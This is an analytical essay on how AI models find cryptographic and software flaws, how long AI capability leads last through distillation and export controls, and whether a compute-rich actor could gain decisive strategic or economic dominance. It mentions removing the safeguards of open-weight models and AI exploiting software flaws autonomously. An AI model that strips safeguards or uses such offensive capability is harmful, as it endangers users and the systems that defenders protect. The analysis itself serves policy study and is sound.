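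Post-quantum ciphers use different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's standards. Moving to the new ciphers should be enough, unless AI finds a serious flaw in those too. According to Martin, Anthropic's quantum attack on lattice problems, published the same week, would need far more than 2^1000 operations to break even the weakest versions of the standards. The cryptographers who reviewed the attack advised organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics. If two schemes each had a 10% chance of failing independently, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The real risk is probably higher, because a general advance in AI could break both.

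Green thinks AI has become good at codebreaking at a fortunate time. Engineers are already replacing the old public-key algorithms, so public attacks can remove weak candidates before anyone depends on them and give people more confidence in the rest. HAWK's designers, for example, withdrew it before it became a standard. If Mythos Preview had found its flaw ten years later, engineers might have had to replace HAWK in millions of devices.

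A post on the forum LessWrong, *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, argues that a sufficiently capable AI would still favour the attacker, because companies are slow to change their ciphers. Both views can be right, because public attacks improve the ciphers people will use in the 2030s, while stored messages and old equipment depend on ciphers that people chose years ago. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a 2026 American executive order moved the federal government's deadline for changing ciphers from 2035 to 2030, which still leaves about four years.

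### Finding flaws in software

Attackers can often ignore the cipher and look for mistakes in the software around it. A message that is safe in transit can still be read on a phone that an attacker controls. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could, on its own, find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried, including several major cryptographic libraries. The flaws in those libraries were mistakes programmers made when implementing sound mathematics.

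When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected companies and software maintainers early access so they could start fixing the flaws. More than 99% were still unpatched at the time, partly because many had only recently been found.

Fixing a flaw takes more steps than finding one, and most of them still depend on people. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch. Anthropic says it is hard for these processes to keep pace with the number of flaws AI finds. Saarinen said in August that software patching was at an all-time high.

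Finding flaws faster does little on its own for a defender with a backlog of repairs. If AI finds 100 flaws a week and the maintainers can repair 20, they will have 800 unrepaired flaws after ten weeks. Doubling the rate of discovery would leave 1,800. The maintainers would benefit if the AI could identify which 20 to repair first, but the right order depends on who uses the software and what an attacker might want from them. AI that writes and tests patches would help more, though a hospital may still delay installing a patch if it has to restart its computers during the day.

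So far, AI seems to have helped criminals mainly by making their attacks faster and cheaper. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

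This account covers only the attacks the agency saw, and a state with a secret collection of new flaws would use them sparingly and try to leave no trace. Still, the account shows that attackers don't need superhuman skill when many organisations haven't installed existing patches.

### Proving that software is safe

Defenders can use the same mathematical skill to prove that a program is free of whole classes of flaws. In formal verification, a programmer states a property, such as "this program never reads memory it shouldn't", and a computer checks a proof that the code satisfies it.

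People have been able to write machine-checked proofs about software for decades, but it was too expensive for most programs. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it had to repair flaws before it could finish the proof.

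The two projects proved different things, so their results don't show that AI can now do 123 times the work done on seL4. The seL4 team proved that the whole kernel does what its detailed specification says. The proofs for the libraries cover narrower properties. For one library, they show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Memory errors could still occur with longer inputs or in multithreaded programs.

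Even a complete proof of a program covers only the properties someone specified. A program can be proven free of memory errors and still show one customer's bank balance to another. The original proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, and it did not rule out information leaks through how long operations take. Proofs also cannot prevent a caller from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

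Proof can nevertheless assure defenders that a certain kind of flaw is absent, which ordinary patching can't do. A maintainer who has repaired 100 flaws doesn't know whether there is a 101st. But as long as a proof's assumptions hold, even an attacker with a thousand times as much compute won't find a flaw of the kind it rules out.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

The balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on who has the better model. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and a better model finds everything a weaker one finds and more. If the defender's model finds 90 and the defender repairs them all, an attacker with the same model will find nothing new. An attacker whose model finds 97 will have seven flaws that the defender doesn't know about. When the defender gets the better model a few months later, the defender will find and repair those seven too.

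Slow patching gives much weaker attackers an opportunity. If the defender has repaired only half of the 90 flaws, an attacker with the same model can use the other 45. This seems closer to the current situation, and it helps criminals with cheap models as well as states with a lot of computing power. A patch can also reveal the flaw it repairs, so organisations that are slow to install it may be in more danger after its release than before.

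In the long run, defenders have some strong advantages. As Saarinen puts it, "AI can't find bugs that aren't there". Developers can search their own code before they release it, and they can consult the design documents and the programmers who wrote it. Users of symmetric ciphers can choose longer keys, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. Going from 128 to 256 bits multiplies that work by 2^128 but makes AES only about 40% slower.

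But developers also keep writing new software. If they use AI to produce ten times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, they will create ten times as many flaws. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests suggests that maintaining quality will take deliberate effort. Defenders will gain only if developers use some of what AI saves them to search for flaws, test code and prove it correct.

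AI will probably help attackers more than defenders for the next few years, and may help defenders more after that. The dangerous period will differ greatly between organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027, and the American government has until 2030 to replace its own. Large technology companies can install most patches within days or weeks. Small organisations and owners of equipment that can't be updated may remain exposed for the 10 to 20 years that replacing a standard has usually taken. If AI shows that public-key encryption is impossible, defenders will have no way to restore private communication between strangers.

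A compute-rich actor's best-defended rivals may therefore be vulnerable for only months at a time, while ordinary companies and public services remain vulnerable for years. Reading a ministry's old messages or disrupting a rival's water supply could still be very valuable. But the actor's own ministries and water companies use similar software, and other attackers can probably find many of the same flaws with weaker models.

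## How long a lead lasts

A result that is easy to check is usually easy to copy. A rival who obtains a faster kernel can test and time it within minutes, and one who obtains a Lean proof can verify it without trusting its author. Judgement about which experiments to run is harder to copy, because outsiders can't easily tell whether it was good. An actor that is ahead only in checkable domains therefore has the kind of lead that rivals can copy most easily.

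Rivals can benefit from learning that a problem has been solved, even without seeing the solution. In October OpenAI fully solved about 234 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. A rival with an equally good model and a list of those 234 could skip the rest and make only about 6% as many attempts. Rivals also learn from news of a result which answer to look for. OpenAI had some agents try to prove that a fluid can reach infinite speed and others try to disprove it, but anyone repeating the search now would only need to try to prove it.

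Even a careful warning can reveal which encryption is weak. When the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades in December, it did not identify the algorithms at risk (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Outside experts soon inferred from the official wording that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably affected. If they are right, other codebreakers now know to focus on those curves.

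### The value of a lead that decays

In a simple model, a lead shrinks by the same percentage every month. If it starts at size L₀, its size after time t is

L(t) = L₀e^(−t/τ),

where τ is its average life. Adding up the lead over all future time gives L₀ × τ, the initial size times the average life. The half-life, the time it takes to shrink by half, is about 0.69τ.

If a result is initially worth $100 million a month to its owner and has a half-life of three months, its average life is 4.3 months and its total value is about $430 million. With a half-life of two years, its average life is nearly 35 months and its total value is about $3.5 billion, eight times as much.

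| Time since discovery | Lead remaining (half-life of 3 months) | Lead remaining (half-life of 2 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 92% |
| 6 months | 25% | 84% |
| 1 year | 6% | 71% |
| 2 years | 0.4% | 50% |

The half-life matters even more if the owner can't use the result immediately. An owner who needs a year to start using it gets only 6% of the original total with the shorter half-life, but 71% with the longer one. The longer-lived lead is then worth about 90 times as much as the shorter-lived one.

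New discoveries can replace those that rivals have copied. An actor that makes one equally valuable discovery a month will eventually have a steady lead worth about 4.3 new discoveries if each discovery's advantage halves every three months, or about 35 if it halves every two years. The actor has to keep up this pace to maintain its lead. This calculation leaves out leads that grow because the actor reinvests its gains.

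Some leads end suddenly. A government that learns its cipher is broken may replace it, which ends the attacker's advantage over new messages. The formula still gives the right average for many such secrets if each has the same chance of exposure every month.

### Several discoverers at once

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). OpenAI probably had its proof already and published it in response, so either company could have found its proof weeks before the other.

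The timing is clearer in a July 2026 case described in Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, both heard a talk that raised an open question about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two readable copies. Ragavan gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, checked its progress every two hours and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth used the same model in a separate system that proposed and criticised solutions. Ragavan and Sahai's team submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart, about two weeks after the idea came up.

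Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. Once a capable model was on sale, anyone who knew the problem could use the model to try to solve it. Ananth was not surprised that someone else had done so, and told Scientific American that "everybody has access to it."

The Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute about credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, but they had not yet published. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

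If Buckmaster is right, hearing about unpublished work was enough for a rival with thousands of agents to overtake the people doing it. If OpenAI is right, two groups independently worked on the same problem at about the same time. The lead was short in either case, and so was OpenAI's own, because ten weeks later Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that a fluid can reach infinite speed without the outside force that OpenAI's proof required.

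Anthropic and OpenAI also separately found undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography, both "in recent months", according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). They have not said whether the weaknesses are the same.

These cases don't establish how long a discovery typically goes unmatched, because near-ties attract attention, while few people notice when a year passes without anyone matching a result. They do show that a large budget gives little protection against a rival who has a similar model and is asking the same question.

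### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, provide a better measure of how quickly an ability spreads. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first date on which a public proprietary model had scored as well. The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind at its release in November, and the gap will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

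The gap seems to be larger in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best proprietary models released four months earlier, but in the simulated attack it only matched a model that was nearly seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

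| What was compared | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Nearly 7 months |
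| Cybersecurity index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so followers have been catching up. But its comparison doesn't show how soon they will match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's AI evaluation centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest proprietary American models.

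A lag of four months means followers can do in April what the leader could do in December. The leader will usually have improved by then, so it can stay ahead indefinitely even though each ability spreads within months. These figures compare only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

A leader also has to stay ahead of every follower, and there are many. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China. If 30 laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of reproducing a result in a given month, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would succeed.

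### Export controls and distillation

The United States tries to slow Chinese developers by restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines. Anthropic's essay *2028* (2026) argues for going further. In May 2026, the company estimated the American lead at several months or more and argued that tighter policy could extend it to 12 to 24 months. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI that helps with the research strengthens this effect.

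According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have kept up by getting around the controls in two ways. One is to obtain restricted chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia. The rules covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

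Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs. Distillation works particularly well in checkable domains, because the copier can run every answer through a checker and train only on those that pass, without repeating the leader's search for them.

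Anthropic's estimate of the possible lead is plausible, although the company would benefit from the policies it recommends, since they would hold back competitors that often charge much lower prices. Anthropic cites a study that found America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stricter controls. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, a rival with an eleventh of the leader's compute will reach that ability about 21 months later (ln 11 / ln 4 = 1.73 years). If it falls tenfold a year, the delay is about 12 months. The calculation assumes that both sides use the same share of their compute for training and that the rival learns of each new algorithm immediately.

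At least one Chinese company has done much better than that. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates suggest GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training compute, although its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot may have distilled American models, found better algorithms or trained more heavily for the kinds of tasks in the index. If better algorithms account for most of its success, blocking distillation won't give American companies a lead of close to two years.

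By November the restrictions seemed to be having more effect. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month lead would be much longer than the 93 days Raschka measured, but shorter than the one Anthropic hopes for.

Attempts to extend a lead may also provoke rivals into working harder. Mateusz, writing before Anthropic's essay, criticised earlier calls for an American race to decisive AI, arguing that China might respond with a similar project, as the Soviet Union did to the American atomic bomb, or try to sabotage the American one. Mateusz and colleagues had found evidence suggesting that the Chinese government was more interested in particular uses of AI than in world domination, so a race might create the rival it was meant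 to defeat. Anthropic points out that China's big programmes to develop its own chips began years before the export controls. That is a good answer for chips, but it doesn't show how much more China would spend if it believed that falling behind would mean permanent defeat.

A lead in ability may also matter less if customers prefer cheaper models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American strategy of building the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheap open-weight ones. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster.

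### What makes a lead last longer

A company can prevent distillation by not releasing its model. If it keeps a model private for six months, and rivals then need four months of access to copy it, the lead lasts ten months. The company can still publish the model's results without giving rivals the system that can produce more. OpenAI did this with the Navier–Stokes proof, and Anthropic's lattice results also came from an internal research model, according to Martin.

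Keeping a model private means giving up the income from selling it, and it doesn't stop employees from changing jobs or rivals from building something similar. A compromise is to sell the model but block some of its uses. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards that prevent their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Blocking uses works only until an open-weight model has the same ability, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

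Some results are of little use to a rival that copies them. A better rule for dividing work on Google's TPUs has no value to a company without TPUs, and small savings matter mainly to owners of many chips. Such leads can last as long as the difference in hardware does.

A rival who knows only that a result exists must also pay to repeat the search. With a tenth as many agents, the 88-hour Navier–Stokes search would take about 37 days, and with a hundredth it would take a year, assuming that the model was equally good and the work divided perfectly. But a large company can afford a search costing a few million dollars, and the attack on HAWK cost only about $100,000. More compute protects a lead for long only when the search would occupy a large share of the leader's machines for months. Even then, better models will make the search cheaper to repeat.

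### Two secrets from the history of cryptography

The British discovery of public-key cryptography is a useful test of secrecy. In 1970 James Ellis, of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, heard about the problem in 1973 and solved it in an evening, with a method very close to what we now call RSA. Having a clear statement of the problem and knowing that a solution should exist evidently helped him a great deal.

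American researchers published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976 and invented RSA in 1977. GCHQ had discovered the idea about six years earlier and the method less than four years earlier, so its lead over the public was short, even though it kept its work secret until 1997. It also gained little from the lead, partly because the computers of the early 1970s were too slow and expensive to make the method practical.

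Differential cryptanalysis remained secret for much longer. It is a way of attacking ciphers by studying how small differences between messages affect their encrypted versions. IBM's researchers discovered it by 1974 while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and learned that the NSA already knew about it. They designed DES to resist the attack and, at the agency's request, kept the method and the reasons for their design secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published the method around 1990, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed this account in 1994, and said that publishing the method would have reduced America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

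That lead lasted at least 16 years, and its owners could use it to protect their own cipher and to attack others. But very few cryptographers worked outside government in 1974. If ten groups each had a 1 in 160 chance of finding the method in a given year, the average wait for the first rediscovery would be 16 years. With a thousand equally capable groups, it would be about two months. By selling capable models to the public, AI companies greatly increase the number of people who could rediscover their secrets.

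Governments may still try to keep such discoveries secret. Intelligence agencies have usually kept quiet about ciphers they could break, and AI Frontiers suggests that a government might swear a company to secrecy if the company found a general attack on public-key encryption. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how outsiders had suspected for a while that AI companies were holding back results. Some of the rumours were false, but Anthropic and OpenAI did have unpublished findings. They had told the American government, which warned the public within months, so this secret was much shorter-lived than the one about DES.

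### Whether a short lead can be enough

A lead of a few months could matter much more if technology advanced much faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considered a future in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. By his summary, many people thought that no single project could dominate such a world because trade and theft would spread the technology, other projects would always be close behind, and weaker actors would form coalitions against the leader.

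Kokotajlo replied that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Three years at 10 times the historical pace, or 0.3 years at 100 times, equals about 30 years of ordinary progress. An army with the aircraft and tanks of 1939 would have had a huge advantage over the armies of 1910. The leading project could preserve its lead by hoarding its innovations instead of selling or publishing them.

Even a 30-year lead may not be decisive, because advanced equipment depends on the economy around it. An army sent back 30 years from 1939 would have found few suppliers of its fuel and none of its spare parts. Similarly, a project far ahead in design could have to wait for ordinary factories and power stations.

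The argument also depends on how quickly innovations leak. If progress becomes ten times as fast and rivals still take three years to catch up, the lead grows to 30 years of ordinary progress. If innovations also leak ten times as fast, rivals catch up in 0.3 years and the lead stays at three years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo accepted that the argument fails if leaks speed up tenfold or more. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later said that one of the original essay's key arguments had an important flaw, and advised against including the essay in a collection of the year's best posts.

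Recent data suggest that progress and copying are both getting faster. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag in cybersecurity fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 months in 2026. METR's estimates of the recent speed-up in AI progress include 1.4 times for all developers and about 2 times for Anthropic. If progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, 5.5 months now brings as much progress as 7.7 months did, so the gap in ability has hardly changed. If it is twice as fast, 5.5 months brings as much as 11 months did, so the gap has grown. This comparison is rough because METR did not measure cybersecurity separately.

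For a four-month lead to be worth 30 years of ordinary progress, technology as a whole would have to advance about 90 times as fast as it has historically. AI research might approach that speed before factories, laboratories and armies do. A 30-year lead in software alone would be far less useful in a war than a 30-year lead in all technology.

The followers can also pool their discoveries. If the leader makes ten a month, and each of five followers makes four that the other followers miss, the followers have 20 between them. Rival states often have good reason not to trust one another, but checkable results are easier to share because each follower can test a kernel or verify a proof before relying on it.

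## From technical lead to economic dominance

A technical lead that rivals can match within months may still make an actor dominant if the actor uses it to build a larger lead. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, uses the term decisive economic advantage for a situation in which this keeps happening. The leader reinvests its gains to make further gains, the gap in productivity and income widens, and the follower can't afford any measure that would restore the balance in time. The term refers to whether the gap is growing rather than to its size, so a country that is slightly ahead can have this advantage, and one that is far ahead lacks it if its lead is shrinking.

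### How the gaps feed one another

Sytsma models two competing economies and tracks three gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how much better the leader's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how much more widely the leader uses AI in production.
- **Hardware:** how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and power.

Better technology makes AI worth using in more places, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. Both raise the leader's income, which pays for more hardware. The amount of hardware limits how much AI the leader can run.

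The technology gap normally shrinks as the follower copies the leader, but it can grow if better AI speeds up AI research enough.

In the simplest version of the model, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, so only technology and deployment matter. Let x be the technology gap and z the deployment gap, each measured as the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. Then

rate of change of x = ax + cz

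rate of change of z = dx + bz.

The self-feedbacks a and b are negative if a gap tends to close by itself. The cross-feedbacks c and d measure how much each gap widens the other. Both gaps close in the long run if a + b is negative and ab is greater than cd. Otherwise even a small lead can keep growing.

Sytsma gives illustrative values for several possible futures. Advantages fade quickly in both the "scaling wall" and the "development flywheel", but using AI does little to improve the technology in the scaling wall and a great deal in the flywheel.

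| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Self-feedbacks, a and b | −0.25 and −0.25 | −0.2 and −0.2 |
| Cross-feedbacks, c and d | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| a + b | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| ab | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| cd | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Result | The gaps close | The gaps widen |

The gaps eventually halve about every four years with the scaling-wall values, but double about every year with the flywheel values. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the ratio between leader and follower. With the flywheel values, a leader that starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment would be more than 20 times ahead in both after five years.

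A hardware shortage would slow this down, and the lead would then depend on whether income buys new hardware quickly enough. If e is the effect of income on the hardware gap and h is that gap's self-feedback, the lead can still grow if ce is greater than a(h + e). With Sytsma's flywheel values, ce is 0.09 and a(h + e) is 0.02, so the gaps still widen, but they take about four and a half years to double. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader if it can afford to relieve its own shortage first.

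A better model attracts customers, whose feedback improves it further, but this flywheel is probably weaker in checkable domains. A company can use automatic checkers to train a model on mathematics or kernels without any customers. Customer feedback helps more with qualities that no machine can score, such as whether a report was useful to the person who asked for it.

### What the simulations found

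Nobody knows the right values for these feedbacks, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. Each run covered 20 years and began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

The gaps closed in about 21% of the runs. In another 28% they widened slowly, leaving the leader's income about 30% higher than the follower's on average after 20 years. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. A longer head start made the largest gaps more common but hardly changed how often gaps closed.

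| Main driver of a hundredfold gap | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology gap | 1,942 | 96% |
| Reinvestment in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Development flywheel alone | 2 | 0.1% |

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The self-feedback of technology ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so it was positive in about 2,500 runs. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who doubts that AI progress will reinforce itself for 20 years should therefore expect a figure much closer to 5% than to 51%.

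Sytsma also keeps the feedbacks constant throughout each run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how shortages of human labour, compute or data could weaken these feedbacks over time.

A follower may also respond by restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains. Sytsma tested the effect of starting these restrictions once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only about 12% of the cases with it.

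### When AI can replace only some inputs

In the main version of Sytsma's model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. That assumption fails if AI is superhuman only where a machine can check the answers, because the economy still needs people for all other work.

The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since an extra left shoe can't replace a missing right one. Two brands of petrol have a very high elasticity. When the elasticity is below one, a shortage of one input limits how much the others can add.

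In an appendix, Sytsma allows AI and human labour to be imperfect substitutes. A gap in AI use then produces a smaller gap in effective labour, but Sytsma argues that this difference disappears once AI does most of the work. Under the appendix's formula, that is true only if the elasticity of substitution is above one. If AI labour grows from equalling human labour to 100 times as much, the share of a small gap in AI use that carries through to effective labour rises from 50% to 91% at an elasticity of 2, but falls to 1% at an elasticity of 0.5.

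A simple example shows what this means for a compute-rich actor. Suppose AI can supply a fifth of an economy's inputs and makes them m times as plentiful, while the other four-fifths stay the same. With an elasticity of σ, output is multiplied by

(0.8 + 0.2 × m^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

When the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes m^0.2. The table compares a leader that makes these inputs 1,000 times as plentiful with a rival that makes them 10 times as plentiful.

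| Elasticity | Rival's output | Leader's output | Leader's output relative to rival's | Share of leader's spending that goes to AI-supplied inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 51 | 25 | 89% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold advantage in AI-supplied inputs makes the leader's economy only about 2% larger than its rival's. More compute would hardly help, because output can't rise above 1.25 times its original level no matter how plentiful those inputs become. At an elasticity of 2, the same advantage makes the leader's economy 25 times as large as its rival's.

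The last column shows why a sector's share of spending can shrink while its output grows rapidly. People buy much more of what has become cheap, but if the elasticity is below one, the price falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises, so spending shifts towards whatever is still scarce.

### Which elasticity is plausible

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between the tasks that make up an economy. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these, because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) notes that perfect substitution would require an elasticity far above existing estimates.

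Computers provide a historical test. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. But the share of American business income that goes to computers as a form of capital rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. This is what we would expect if the elasticity were below one. But the share leaves out some of what people earn from cheap computing, since a company can use computing to sell something else, such as advertising.

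Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if the work software does now, about 2% of American output, became unlimited. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output would rise by about 2%. They repeat the calculation for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of output. Total output then rises by less than 20% at an elasticity of 0.3, rises by 50% at 0.5, and more than triples at 0.75. When AI can do a large part of the work, the size of the gain depends heavily on the elasticity, even among values below one.

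Assuming that AI is superhuman only in checkable domains also determines how far automation spreads, which is the other main point of dispute. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at its past pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and later becomes explosive, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

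Cheap sectors don't necessarily shrink if AI keeps taking over new tasks. In the model from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the spread of automation outweighs the fall in prices, so capital's share of income rises. But automation eventually stops spreading if AI stays confined to checkable work.

For the economy as a whole, an elasticity below one seems more likely over the next few years, because a hospital, for example, can't replace its nurses with more software. The elasticity between competing AI products is high, since the hospital can easily switch from one company's software to another's. The leader could therefore win almost the whole market for AI-written software while that market remained a small part of the economy.

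A low elasticity would also make losing an essential input very damaging. In the example above, if a supplier cuts the AI-supplied fifth of inputs to a tenth of its normal level, output falls by 64% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 25% at an elasticity of 2. An actor that controlled such an input might gain more power by threatening to withhold it than by producing more of it. The threat works only if customers have no other supplier, which is hard to ensure when open-weight models are a few months behind. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) raises a related danger, that an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could do great damage by hacking the financial system.

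### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that the leading country in AI might come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. If every economy grows by 3% a year, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which increases its output further. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one.

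Suppose one economy is twice the size of another, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its size. If the larger one starts at 2% a year and the smaller at 1%, the larger will be three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 and about 50 times after 49.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. To do so, a country would need more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already produce more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.

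No country makes everything it needs, so the leader would also lose a lot by cutting off trade. Davidson imagines output temporarily falling to a third of its previous level. The leader might accept this if it expected to recover within weeks or months, or it might use the threat of cutting off trade to negotiate better terms.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Poorer countries can often grow faster by adopting what richer ones have already invented. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many developing nations have grown faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years. AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American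 government would have to block very profitable sales by American companies.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block copying. In a LessWrong comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argues that leaks would become much rarer once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets.

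The members of an alliance that tried this would also have to trust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might overcome members' fear of being left behind.

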